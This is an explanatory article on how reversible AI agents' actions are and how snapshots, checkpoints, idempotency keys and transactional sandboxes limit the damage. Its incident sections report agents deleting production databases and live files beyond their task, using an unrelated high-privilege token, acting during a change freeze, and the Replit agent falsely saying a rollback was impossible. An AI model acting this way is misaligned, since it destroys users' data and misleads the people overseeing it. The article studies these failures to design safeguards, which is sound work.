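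| Irreversible (X) | No compensation exists, or its cost is prohibitive | A settled payment; deleting the only copy of some data |

The name of the first class is a little misleading. Programmers usually call an action idempotent if repeating it has no further effect, as when an agent sets a price to $40 twice. But setting a price changes the world, so it does not belong in class I as the paper defines it.

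The classes come from a study of what happens when a user changes the instructions while an agent is working. If an earlier action conflicts with the new instructions, its class determines what the agent must do to adapt. An idempotent action requires no correction, and a reversible one requires only its inverse. A compensable action always leaves some loss, and after a conflicting irreversible action the agent cannot fully satisfy the new instructions. Zhai and colleagues conclude that "an agent's flexibility is bounded by its reversibility". The proof follows from the definitions, so the conclusion is only as reliable as the labels on the actions. A better model can't reduce the work or loss once the agent has acted, although it might have avoided or postponed the action.

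They also define a reversibility ratio for a task:

ρ = (idempotent tools + reversible tools) ÷ all tools available for the task

The paper concludes from this that a run of n actions will contain, on average, at least (1 − ρ) × n actions with unavoidable costs. That holds only if the share of actions that use compensable or irreversible tools is at least as large as those tools' share of the toolset. An agent with one tool for reading files and another for making payments has a ρ of 0.5, so the formula predicts at least 50 such actions in 100. In practice the agent might read 99 files and make one payment. The formula misses this because ρ doesn't account for how often the agent uses each tool.

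When a user changes a request partway through a task, the agent should return to the point just before the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request. Zhai and colleagues prove that this rule minimises the total cost, provided that rolling back further never reduces the cost of compensation or wasted work. Suppose an agent planning a party checks the calendar, drafts a guest list, books an indoor restaurant and writes a menu, and the user then asks for an outdoor barbecue. The booking is the earliest such action, so the agent should cancel it and plan again from the point just before it. Going back further would discard the guest list unnecessarily, while keeping the booking would leave the conflict in place.

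They tested the rule on event planning, travel and report writing, comparing five ways of responding to a change across 1,008 runs. The rule discarded an average of 0.78 completed steps per run, against 11.41 for undoing everything and starting again. A separate language model rated the results almost equally, at 3.07 and 3.17 out of 5. The rule used more computing, at about 137,000 tokens (units of text) per run against 117,000. The tools were simulated and already labelled with their classes, so the experiment shows what an agent can do with correct labels, which real services rarely supply.

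### Reverse plans and the conditions for using them

Automated planning, the branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions to reach a goal, has an older definition. Chrpa, Faber and Morak (2021), in *Universal and Uniform Action Reversibility*, trace the idea of a reverse plan to work by Eiter, Erdem and Faber in 2008. An action a is reversible in a state s if there is a sequence of actions π such that:

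s = γ(γ(s, a), π)

Here γ(s, a) is the state that results from taking action a in state s, and the outer γ gives the state after the whole sequence π. The formula therefore holds only if π leads back to exactly s.

Chrpa and colleagues give the example of a truck that drives from A to B along a one-way road. If other roads lead from B to C and from C to A, the drive is reversible, although no single action reverses it. If no route leads back, it is irreversible. Reversibility can also depend on the rest of the state. If each place has room for only one truck, the route through C works only while C is empty. They call an action *universally* reversible if a way back exists from every state in which the action is possible, and *uniformly* reversible if the same sequence of actions reverses it in all the states under consideration.

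This definition requires only that a sequence of actions exists that would undo the effect. To undo a real agent's action, someone also has to know the sequence, have permission to run it, and run it while it still works.

Finding a sequence of actions that undoes an earlier action can be difficult even with a perfect description of the world. Morak, Chrpa and colleagues (2020) show in *On the Reversibility of Actions in Planning* that deciding whether such a sequence exists is, in general, at least as hard as planning itself. No known method solves every large problem of this kind in a practical amount of time. An agent working with commercial software lacks a perfect description and relies mostly on documentation and guesses.

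*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes a stricter test for exact restoration. There must be a full record of the earlier state, and the person or agent responsible must already have the authority to write that state back without anyone else's help. No outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A log of every old value in a database would meet the first requirement, but the agent might still lack write access, and a customer might already have read the new values.

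Their scheme has five classes, from R0 for no effect to R4 for irreversible. It adds R3, between compensable and irreversible, for recovery that needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort. They applied the scheme to 536 tools that agents can use. In their draft labels, 333 tools have no effect and 115 of the other 203 are irreversible. The labels are judgments about tools, not counts of agents' actions, and they are hard to make consistently. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them with AI assistance, 75 new ratings matched the draft and 67 were more severe. Some of the disagreement came from different assumptions about who might have seen a change and who could reverse it.

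Timing affects how much it costs to undo an action, as well as whether it can be undone. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) gives the example of a shopping agent that places an order and then tries to get the item back in its cart. Every action costs one unit except returning a delivered item, which costs ten. Before the order ships, the agent can cancel it, search for the item and add it to the cart again, for a total cost of 3. After shipping, it has to return the item instead of cancelling the order, which raises the total to 12.

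The cost is 12 only if everything goes well. The item may become unavailable just as the agent tries to add it, forcing the agent to search and try again. The agent will eventually succeed if the item keeps coming back, but there is no upper limit on what the attempts could cost. Canonaco and colleagues therefore distinguish between the lowest possible cost of undoing an action and a guaranteed limit on that cost.

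### Five cases that change class

The same command can fall into different classes depending on when somebody tries to reverse it and what else has happened:

| Action | When reversal is still possible | When it is too late |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a file | Someone can restore a surviving copy | No usable copy survives |
| Sending an email | The recipient has not read it and the mail system lets the sender withdraw it | The recipient has read it |
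| Making a bank transfer | The bank has not settled it and accepts a cancellation | The money belongs to the recipient |
| Leaking a password | The owner changes it before anyone uses it | Somebody has used it to copy private data |
| Changing a price | No customer has ordered at the new price | Customers have ordered and made plans |

A backup makes a file deletion reversible only if the same deletion cannot also remove the backup. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) describes a fund that kept duplicate systems in more than one Google region, which did not protect it when Google deleted its infrastructure. The fund would have lost all the data it stored with Google if it had not also kept a backup with another company.

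Researchers disagree about how to classify a sent email. Zhai and colleagues class it as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi class deliberately sending content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can later delete the stored message. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) likewise give external side effects a reversibility score of zero in *POLAR*. The disagreement matters less if one considers what was wrong with the email. A correction can fix a wrong meeting time, especially if it arrives before the meeting, but it can't undo sending a patient's medical file to the wrong person.

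Once a bank transfer has settled, returning the money is someone else's decision. The recipient may agree to send it back, but that would be a new payment, and the agent cannot force it. A leaked password is in some ways easier to deal with, since its owner can replace it within minutes. Replacing it prevents further access with the old password but does not recover anything an intruder has already copied. The owner also may not know whether an intruder got in, so it may be impossible to tell which column of the table applies.

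Correcting a price in a database does not undo the orders customers placed while it was wrong. Suppose an agent lowers a price from $400 to $40 by mistake, and somebody restores it an hour later, after 25 customers have ordered. Honouring their orders would cost the shop $9,000 in lost revenue. Cancelling them would disappoint customers who may have turned down other offers, and it may be illegal.

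Small experiments by Waghmare and Sufi show that the same action can be reversible in one setting and not in another, even when there are no outside observers. In one experiment, they typed text into a web page, closed the tab and reopened it with the browser's restore command. Text in a plain box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Text came back in all three browsers if the page had been saving every change locally, and was lost in all three if it was in an unsaved rich-text editor. The test methods differed between browsers, so the browsers may not explain the whole difference. Still, labeling "close tab" as always reversible or always irreversible would be wrong in some of these cases.

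They also tested Git, a program that tracks versions of files. Its documented method for undoing a commit (a saved version) worked for an ordinary commit. When the commit completed a merge of two lines of work, the method restored the files but lost Git's record that a merge had been under way.

Restoring the old state can destroy work that other people have done since. In another of their tests, an agent edited a file, and someone then made a legitimate change to a different paragraph. Restoring the whole earlier file erased the later change in all four versions of the test, while a merge that removed only the agent's edit preserved it. Similarly, when the agent created a database table and someone later added a row, deleting the table returned the database to its original state but destroyed the new row. Restoring the file and deleting the table both count as successes under the planning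 definition, which compares the result only with the state before the agent acted.

### How a way back expires

Some actions can be undone only for a limited time. Railway, a company that hosts software and databases, keeps daily backups for 6 days, weekly ones for 27 and monthly ones for 89, according to its *Backups* documentation page. If a customer uses only daily backups and notices a wrong deletion after a week, every remaining backup will date from after the deletion. Even with all three schedules, no backup from before the deletion will remain after 89 days.

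Railway explains in the support thread *Postgres backup restore creates volume that never attaches, then is garbage-collected* that a customer's data had disappeared from the database before the oldest backup was made, so every backup held an empty database. Railway eventually rebuilt the records from the deleted data itself, but ordinary customers cannot count on that.

An agent can also cause an irreversible loss through a series of steps that each look reversible. Suppose it deletes a folder of old contracts to free up space. The deletion is reversible because a backup still holds them. The agent then finds that the backup storage is nearly full and replaces the old backup with a fresh copy of the disk. Normally that would be harmless, because the disk would still hold everything that matters in the old backup. But the contracts are no longer on the disk, so replacing the backup destroys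 the last copy of them.

A series of steps is reversible if each step is reversible in the state where the agent takes it, because someone could then undo the steps in reverse order. In this example, replacing the backup was irreversible when the agent did it. It looked safe only because the usual label for that command is based on the assumption that the original files still exist.

POLAR, a program that checks an agent's proposed actions, scores a series of actions by its weakest step, so one irreversible step reduces the whole score to zero. It also has a class for actions that are reversible only while some condition holds. In their tests, however, Kang and colleagues checked proposed calls against the current state without fully simulating the state each call would produce. If an agent proposed the deletion and the backup replacement together, such a check could approve both, because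 both copies would still exist during the check.

The migration has the same weakness. The missing country codes can be recovered only while the old database exists. Deleting that database is a normal last step in a migration, and an agent that did not know the codes were missing would have no reason to keep it.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company whose software runs reservations, payments and customer records for rental businesses, mostly car hire firms. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database, the live database its customers depend on. The company's founder, Crane, published a long account the next day, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

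The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The deletion required an access token, a string of characters that works like a password for software, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to its task.

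Someone at PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains. Crane had not known that it could also delete production data. Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the token had the widest access Railway offers. Crane complained that Railway had no properly limited tokens. Abdelwahab replies that narrower ones existed, down to a single project and environment, but concedes that the token creation process did not make the choice obvious.

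The agent then sent Railway a single volumeDelete request with a volume's identifier, and Railway's system did not ask for confirmation. By Crane's account, the deletion took nine seconds and erased the production database. It also erased the volume's backups, which Railway stored in the same place. PocketOS's most recent remaining usable backup was three months old.

The next day, a Saturday, people arrived at rental counters to collect cars. The firms had no record of who they were, because three months of reservations and new customer accounts were gone. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database, although the payment company was still billing them. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data.

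The three months of data were recovered, although many accounts of the incident rely on that first post and describe the data as lost. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reports that Crane announced the recovery on the Sunday and that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, confirmed it. Both said the restoration took about 30 minutes once they were in contact. Abdelwahab writes that PocketOS was running again with all its data. Railway keeps additional off-site copies in case of disasters, and the deletion had made the customer's own backups look unavailable in its dashboard.

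The deleted data was recoverable all along, but Crane did not know about the recovery method and had no permission to use it. In Waghmare and Sufi's terms, the deletion was hard to recover from rather than irreversible, because recovery depended on people at another company. The recovery also came too late for Saturday's customers. Any reservations the firms entered into the three-month-old copy over the weekend would have had to be merged into the recovered data, because replacing the copy with the recovered database would have erased them.

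Other Railway customers had less success. Eleven days earlier, antjanlaban (2026), in *Postgress volume lost*, had asked for help after deleting the wrong volume with the same request. A Railway employee answered that the deletion was immediate and permanent. Railway's automated support later told shkumbin, in *Project deletion recovery / data restoration request*, that the company does not restore data after deletions that users start themselves. shkumbin had asked months after the deletion, so the data may no longer have existed. Even so, Crane would have been unwise to count on Railway to restore the data.

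The agent misjudged the scope of its action. It wrote afterwards that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the environments shared the volume. Futurism cautions that Crane's account relies heavily on the agent's own explanation. A language model's explanation of an earlier action is new text and may not describe what produced the action. But the scope error is clear without the explanation, because the agent was working on a staging problem and deleted production data.

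The agent also deleted the volume without finding out whether the deletion could be undone. Users who deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to reverse it. The agent's request had no such delay, and by its own account the agent had not read the relevant documentation. Afterwards it wrongly described deleting a volume as irreversible, when Railway could still recover the data.

Railway has since changed its system so that the same request can also be undone within 48 hours, and it now delays deleting the backups. The command was final for customers in mid-April and reversible by the end of the month, though its name did not change. An agent that learned the command's effects from the earlier documentation would now be wrong about them.

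## Snapshots and what they leave out

Railway's 48-hour delay makes one particular command reversible. A *snapshot*, also called a checkpoint, covers much more. It is a saved copy of files, memory or data that someone can use to return a system to an earlier state, whatever the agent has done since. The snapshot's *recovery boundary* separates what it can restore from what it can't. For example, a snapshot of the agent's computer can bring back a deleted file but can't withdraw a sent email.

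Snapshots can reverse changes, but they do not provide a fallback. After a restore, the same agent usually resumes the task from the earlier point and may make the same mistake.

### What a snapshot can save

An agent's state exists in several places. The *framework*, the software that connects the language model to its tools, keeps the conversation and a list of finished and pending steps. The agent's files are on a disk, and the programs it has started hold data in memory. If all of this runs in a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, one snapshot can capture it all. A database usually runs elsewhere and has its own snapshots.

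In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) compare five systems that differ in what they save and when. LangGraph and CrewAI are frameworks for building agents, and Hermes and Cline are ready-made agents. E2B provides *sandboxes*, closed-off environments where an agent can run programs without affecting the rest of the machine.

| System | What it saves | When it saves | What a restore leaves alone |
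|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Messages, intermediate results, pending steps | After each step of the workflow | Files and running programs |
| CrewAI | Task progress, outputs, the agents' memory | After each completed task, by default | Files and running programs |
| Hermes | Project files | Before file changes and commands it recognises as destructive | Running programs and all but the latest turn of the conversation |
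| Cline | Project files, linked to a point in the task history | After file changes and terminal commands | Running programs |
| E2B | All files, memory and running programs in the sandbox | When the developer's code asks for it | Everything outside the sandbox |

Hermes takes snapshots only if the user has turned them on. Even then, it skips any file larger than 10 MB, so it could not restore a 12 MB spreadsheet.

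Files and memory have to return to the same moment, because each depends on the state of the other. Suppose a program reads a settings file into memory, and someone then restores only the files to an earlier version. The program keeps using the newer settings, although they are no longer on the disk. If someone restores only the memory, the program may add a line to a file that already contains it.

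Wu and colleagues describe a more serious case, in which an agent removes malicious code from a project, scans the project and records that it is clean. If a restore brings back the files from before the clean-up but keeps the conversation, the agent still has a record of a passed scan and may release the infected version. Cline allows this kind of restore because its users can restore the files and the task history separately.

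To find out how often restores go wrong, Wu and colleagues ran each of the five systems on 347 tasks, mostly terminal and database work, and restored one randomly chosen checkpoint per run. In 67% of the 1,735 runs, the restore was incomplete, meaning that some state that later work depended on did not return to its condition at the checkpoint. In 28%, the restored parts came from different moments and contradicted each other. These contradictions occurred only in Hermes and Cline, in about 70% of their runs. E2B had neither problem in any run, because it saves files and memory together.

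These figures count state mismatches that could affect a task's outcome. The number of tasks that would have failed as a result could be much lower.

### Copy-on-write

Saving everything together used to be slow because the simplest method copies the whole machine each time. Faster systems use *copy-on-write*, which copies a piece of data only when something is about to change it.

Turso describes its AgentFS file system, which works this way, as having two layers of files. The base layer holds the originals and never changes. The upper layer starts empty. When the agent reads a file, the system looks in the upper layer first and then in the base. When the agent edits an original file, the system copies it to the upper layer and changes the copy. When the agent deletes a file, the system puts a marker in the upper layer that hides the original.

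If a project has 10,000 files and the agent edits three and deletes one, the upper layer contains the three edited files and a marker for the deleted one. Discarding that layer undoes all the agent's changes, and nobody has to copy the other 9,996 files in advance.

Databases can use the same principle. Neon, which hosts databases for the app-building company Replit, keeps a history of changes, typically for up to seven days. It can restore an earlier state by creating a branch of the database as it was at a chosen moment. The branch shares its unchanged data with the original, so it takes little time or space to create.

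### DeltaBox

Speed matters most when an agent goes back often. In a *tree search*, an agent tries one solution, returns to an earlier point and tries another, perhaps dozens of times in one task. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaBox*, describe a sandbox for this kind of work. They found that an average of 12.2% of the memory and about 0.005% of the file data changed between two steps of a search, so DeltaBox saves only the changes.

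DeltaBox saves a checkpoint while the agent waits for the language model's next response. At that moment the agent has finished its last action, so no file is half written. DeltaBox then freezes the writable file layer and puts a new, empty one on top. The frozen layer becomes part of the base, and all later changes go into the new layer.

Freezing a layer is difficult because Linux's standard layered file system fixes its layers when it starts. Changing them normally requires closing every open file. In these workloads, that meant restarting the agent's program, which took 0.4 to 17 seconds. Dong and colleagues modified the file system so that it can switch layers while files are open. A file that was open during the switch moves to the right layer the next time the agent uses it.

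The memory needs a different method. DeltaBox uses *fork*, an operation in Unix-like systems, to duplicate the agent's running program, then freezes the duplicate as a template. The duplicate initially shares the original's memory, and the system copies a page of memory only when one of the two programs changes it, so this is copy-on-write again. DeltaBox also writes the program's state to disk in the background, in case it later has to discard the template to free memory.

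A coordinating program pairs the frozen layer with the frozen template. The checkpoint becomes available only once both parts exist, so a crash halfway through can't leave a checkpoint with new files and old memory.

To restore a checkpoint, DeltaBox stops the current program, switches the file system back to the saved layers and forks the template, which stays unchanged for the next restore. The new program receives no instructions until both it and the file system are ready, and then continues from just after the checkpoint.

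Dong and colleagues tested DeltaBox on tree searches from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems for agents to fix. They compared it with E2B and CubeSandbox, which save whole virtual machines, and with a simple method that copies the files back and repeats the agent's earlier actions. The average times were:

| Method | Saving a checkpoint | Restoring a checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaBox | 10.83 ms | 1.86 ms |
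| E2B | 1,072 ms | 424.7 ms |
| CubeSandbox | 839.8 ms | 643.9 ms |
| Copying and replaying | 313.2 ms, once per run | 14,221 ms |

The 10.83 milliseconds add no delay, because the agent is waiting for the language model anyway. In the simple method, copying files accounts for only 4% of the 14.2-second restore. Restarting the agent's program and repeating its earlier actions take up the rest.

A search in this test saved about 26 checkpoints and restored about 28. At average speeds, DeltaBox would add about 0.05 seconds to such a search, E2B about 40 seconds, and restoring by copying and replaying more than six minutes. Complete runs, which include other small delays, took 1–2% longer with DeltaBox than the model and its actions took alone, and 64–86% longer with E2B.

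Restoring an agent's local state therefore adds too little overhead to justify saving only occasionally. But keeping many checkpoints does take memory, and without limits, DeltaBox's memory use grew 4.7-fold within 28 checkpoints. To reduce this, DeltaBox can cap the number of templates, delete checkpoints the search can no longer reach, and skip checkpoints for steps that only read files.

A DeltaBox checkpoint covers the agent's program and the files of its current project, not the whole virtual machine. If the agent changes a system setting elsewhere in the machine, the change survives the restore. Dong and colleagues also state that the system does not undo remote changes. Repeating a download is harmless, but they say a write to an outside database requires cooperation from the service itself.

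### The payment that happens twice

A restore can do harm when the agent has already acted on the outside world. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to send $500 to Bob. It makes up a unique reference number, and the bank completes the transfer. The agent then contacts a service that confirms receipts, gets a malformed reply and crashes. Its framework automatically restores it to the checkpoint just before the transfer.

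| Moment | The agent's record | Received by Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Payment due, not yet sent | $0 |
| First transfer, reference A | $500 sent | $500 |
| Crash and restore | Payment due, not yet sent | $500 |
| Second transfer, reference B | $500 sent | $1,000 |

The restore correctly returned every saved item to its earlier state. The agent's record was accurate when the framework saved it, but the later transfer made it false. Without the restore, the agent would still have had a record of the first payment.

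Banks and payment companies have a standard defence against repeated requests, the *idempotency key*, which is a label that the sender attaches to a request. The receiver stores the key with the result, and if a second request arrives with the same key, it returns the stored result without paying again. An ordinary program can save the key before sending the request, so if it then crashes, it can read the key back and safely send an identical request.

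This fails when a language model writes the request. In the example, the reference number was the key, and the agent created it after the checkpoint. Restoring the checkpoint erased the number, so the agent made up a new one, and the bank had no reason to connect the two transfers.

Setting a model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses its words, to zero does not solve the problem. Zheng and colleagues point out that rounding differences in the processors can still lead to different text from one run to the next. Wu and colleagues found that in 68% of their runs, a restored agent repeating its work after a checkpoint diverged in a way that could matter to the task.

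Zheng and colleagues tested the double payment using the coding agent Claude Code, running Qwen3-32B, and a simulated bank that rejected repeated reference numbers. All 10 trials with a restore produced a duplicate payment, and none of the 10 without a restore did. The test was small and used one model, and the researchers placed the checkpoint immediately before the transfer, where it would cause trouble. The results show that the bank's check fails in this situation, but the test did not measure how often the situation arises.

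Duplicate actions occur in practice. Zheng and colleagues surveyed 12 agent frameworks and counted at least 45 reported problems with the side effects of tool calls, including emails that CrewAI sent twice and repeated charges in the automation tool n8n. None of the frameworks guaranteed that a tool call would take effect exactly once. Some of the reported problems, such as a bug that runs the same step twice, don't involve restores, so the count is evidence of a wider weakness in how frameworks handle outside actions.

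### Ways to prevent the repeat

One remedy is to have ordinary software, rather than the model, derive the key from something that existed before the checkpoint, such as the invoice number. The second transfer would then carry the same key as the first. Wu and colleagues trace a double payment they produced in LangGraph partly to the lack of such a stable identifier. The remedy works only with services that accept keys. Even then, there is a problem if the agent changes the amount on its second attempt, because the bank has two different requests under one key.

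Changing the order in which an agent pays and saves a checkpoint does not help much. If it pays first and crashes before saving, it has no record of the payment when it restarts, so it pays again. If it records the payment first and crashes before paying, it treats the payment as done when it restarts, and the recipient never gets the money.

Wu and colleagues tested 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed online resources. They tried both taking the action before recording it and recording it first. Each time, they caused a failure between the two steps and then resumed from the latest checkpoint. Recovery repeated or skipped an action in 90 workflows when the action came first and in 93 when the record came first. These rates apply to a failure at the worst possible moment. In their larger test, only 2.3% of runs had a problem with unrecorded outside effects, mainly because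 few of the tasks used outside services.

Zheng and colleagues propose an effect log that would sit between the agent and its tools and record every irreversible call. The log would be stored outside the agent's checkpoint, so restoring the checkpoint would not erase it. After a restore, a second language model would compare each new call with the log. If the agent tried to send Bob the same $500 under a new reference number, the log would return the bank's original response without contacting the bank. If the recipient had changed, the system would block the call, show the agent the earlier entry and require it to start an explicitly separate branch of work.

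The log had not been built when the paper was published, and the model that compares requests could make mistakes. A user may want to pay Bob $500 twice, for two months' rent, and the second request would look much like a repeat of the first. The log would also have to handle approvals, since restoring a snapshot can bring back a permission that the agent has already used.

### Planarian's snapshots of a remote database

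For some services, a snapshot can also cover effects outside the sandbox. *PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that corrects records in a remote database and writes a local report of its corrections. Restoring only the local files would remove the report but leave the corrections in place. The paper's system, Planarian, combines a snapshot of the sandbox with instructions for reversing the database changes.

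Every database request passes through a program that rewrites it. Before a change, the program copies the old values of the affected rows. It then makes the change and records which rows it touched. The database treats these three steps as a single transaction, so either all of them take effect or none do. To roll back, Planarian goes through the records from newest to oldest, restoring the old values and deleting any rows the agent added. It then restores the local files and programs.

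Planarian blocks any request that it cannot reverse. If the agent's payment tool ran through Planarian, and Planarian had no way to reverse a transfer, the $500 would never leave the account. This would prevent the double payment, but also the payment the user wanted. The prototype supports only database operations, and each additional kind of service would need its own reversal rules.

Guo and colleagues also assume that nobody else changes the data the agent is working on. This is rarely true of a live customer database, where restoring the old values could erase a customer's later update.

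Planarian keeps the agent's conversation intact during a rollback. The framework then adds Planarian's description of the restored state and the results of earlier attempts to the conversation. The agent therefore still has a record of any email it has sent and can learn from failed attempts. In a Mario game, where nothing outside the sandbox was at stake, an agent that could return to earlier points scored 15 times as much as one that could not. In each of two other games, it scored 1.4 times as much.

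Planarian again added little time. Guo and colleagues recorded an agent's requests in 50 database tasks and replayed them, taking a snapshot after every request and rolling back both the sandbox and the database. The tasks took 3% longer than without Planarian. System administration tasks with only local snapshots took 1–3% longer.

Commercial products have similar limits. The security company Rubrik sells a tool that undoes an agent's changes to files, databases and code. In IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, the company's general manager of AI says that bank transfers and other actions outside a customer's own systems are harder to undo.

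### Backups that fail

The recovery boundary describes what a snapshot should restore. Many companies still rely on ordinary backups, and some discover that their backups do not work only after a deletion.

In October 2026, the finished edit of *The Challenge Sverige*, a Swedish reality series, disappeared from a server weeks before its premiere. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* cites a report in the newspaper Aftonbladet, whose sources said the production company had given an AI agent access to the server and that the agent deleted the season. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and instead blamed "the human factor". According to Digital Trends' *A TV show's entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent*, TV4's programme director did not rule out AI involvement.

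The cause remains in dispute, but TV4 says that the backup system failed. The raw footage survived, so the production company can edit the season again, though this will take nearly as much work as the first edit. Aftonbladet put the loss at several hundred days of work, as TechRadar reports in *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show*, and TV4 moved the premiere from 22 November to an unspecified date in 2027.

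An agent can also delete a working backup, as happened with the PocketOS backups that were stored on the same volume as the data. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a developer who told Claude Code to work only on copies of some files. One folder of copies contained 614 links that looked like ordinary folders but led back to the originals. When the agent cleaned up the copies, it followed the links and deleted 48,218 live files in under two minutes. The deletion also destroyed the file contents and history stored in Git that could have restored them. Git could still list the names of thousands of files but could not recover their contents.

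According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, Claude deleted a year of lecture notes while checking page numbers for a law professor at the University of Chicago, who later recovered them through the online storage service Dropbox. As with the Australian trading fund, the data survived because another company held a copy.

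### The Replit deletion

A working snapshot helps only if someone knows about it. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the business-software community SaaStr, was testing an AI agent from Replit. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes at the time.

The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. Lemkin tried one anyway and recovered the data. A Replit spokesperson later told IT Brew that checkpoints had reversed the deletion and that the agent had "hallucinated" when it said a restore was impossible. The Stack points out that Replit's introductory documentation already said a rollback covered database changes.

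Lemkin could have lost the data if the false answer had been more convincing. An agent that has just made a serious mistake is a poor source of advice about recovery, since it may have no better information about the backups than it had about the command. Lemkin told Fortune that, in hindsight, the right response was to challenge the agent's account. Replit has since made its agent search the documentation before it answers such questions.

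The company also separated the databases that developers use for testing from those that serve real customers. This changed the answer to Lemkin's question. According to Replit's current documentation, rolling back to a checkpoint restores the code and the test database but never touches the production database. Developers have to restore production data separately, and if an agent has damaged both code and data, they have to restore the two to matching points in time.

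### Work done since the last snapshot

Even a perfect restore discards whatever legitimate work people have done since the snapshot. The amount depends on how often the system saves and on how quickly somebody notices the error:

lost work = r × (g + d)

Here r is the rate of legitimate changes, g is the gap between the last usable snapshot and the error, and d is the delay between the error and the restore.

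Suppose an online shop receives 20 orders an hour, day and night. At 15:00 an agent scrambles the delivery addresses in the database. The staff restore the database at 18:00. If the shop has only a daily backup from midnight, then g is 15 hours and d is 3 hours, so the shop loses 20 × 18 = 360 orders.

Replit's production databases also keep a continuous history, for seven days by default, and customers can restore to any second within it. The shop could therefore restore to the moment before the error, which reduces g almost to zero. It would still lose the 60 orders that arrived between 15:00 and 18:00. Saving more often can't reduce this number, because it depends only on how long the error goes unnoticed.

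The staff can save those 60 orders by exporting the current database before restoring it, then re-entering the orders. The export has to come first because, according to Replit's documentation, customers can go back further after such a restore but not forward again. Someone in a hurry to undo the agent's mistake could easily skip the export.

If nobody notices the error for eight days, the continuous history no longer reaches back to it. A daily backup might, because Replit lets customers on its higher plans keep daily backups for up to 28 days. With g at 15 hours and d at 192 hours, restoring that backup would discard 4,140 orders, which is probably worse than the scrambled addresses. The staff would do better to open the backup as a separate copy and take only the addresses from it. They would need to know which rows the agent changed, and leave alone any address that a customer has corrected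 since.

Restoring the database also doesn't change the customers' payments. After the evening restore, the shop would have had no record of orders that 60 people had already paid for, unless it had made the export first. PocketOS faced the same mismatch after restoring its three-month-old backup.

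## Transactional sandboxes that hold back outside effects

A snapshot can't bring back a payment that has already gone out. A *transactional sandbox* avoids this problem by giving the agent a private version of the data to work on and holding its messages, payments and other outside actions in a queue until they pass a check. Holding an action this way is called *staging*, and the *commit* is the moment when a staged change becomes lasting or visible outside. Before the commit, the software can cancel the staged changes without having to reverse anything.

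Staging does not provide a fallback. After a cancelled task, either the same agent tries again or the work stops.

### The output commit problem

Engineers met this problem long before AI agents, in distributed systems, groups of computers that work together by exchanging messages. These systems recover from a crash by returning to a saved state. Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues (2002), in *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, point out that the outside world can't go back with them. A printer can't unprint a character, and a cash machine can't recover money it has paid out. To solve this *output commit problem*, the system must make sure, before sending any output, that it could recover the state that produced the output, whatever fails later.

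Strom and Yemini published a solution in 1985, which they also describe in their patent *Optimistic recovery in a distributed processing system*. Each message carries a list D of the latest input on each computer that the message depends on. The computers also keep a list L of the latest input that each of them has saved to permanent storage. An output may leave the system when:

Lₖ ≥ Dₖ for every computer k

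Suppose computer B needs to print a page. The page depends on B's third input, which came from computer A after A had processed its own sixth input, so D = (6, 3). If A has saved only its first five inputs, then L = (5, 3) and B must hold the page. If B printed it anyway and A then crashed, A would restart without its sixth input, and the page would depend on events that never happened in the recovered system. Once A saves the sixth input, B can print.

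The computers keep working in the meantime, so only the output is delayed. Elnozahy and colleagues add that a system must also save any input it receives from outside, because the sender may not be able to reproduce it.

The double payment to Bob in the previous section broke the output rule because the framework released the transfer before saving the reference number that the transfer depended on.

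This rule only protects against crashes. A cash machine that follows it can still pay out the wrong amount. For an AI agent, the check before the commit also has to cover whether the action should happen at all.

### Isolation and commit

An ordinary sandbox limits what an agent can reach, but doesn't check what the agent does within those limits. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files and found that poorly fitting sandboxes contributed to 41 of them. Some sandboxes blocked legitimate work, such as building a project, so the software offered to rerun the command outside the sandbox. Within the sandbox, agents could still delete any project file they had permission to change.

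A transactional sandbox also controls which changes leave it. Existing systems differ in how much work they hold before deciding whether to release it. The sandbox in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) decides after each command. It takes a snapshot before any command that might change something, and discards the snapshot if the command ends without an error. This catches a failed installation, but not a command that deletes the wrong folder without an error.

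Soteria, the planning system described earlier, stages each tool call and commits it once the monitor has inspected the actual arguments (He et al.).

YoloFS, a file system by Zhong and colleagues, stages every file change an agent makes during a session until the user reviews the result. The agent sees its changes as if they were real, but it can't commit them. Agents noticed and undid the damage in 8 of 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects. In the other 3, the harmful changes seemed to fit the goal, so the agents kept them, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time both with and without YoloFS, but they needed less input from the user with it.

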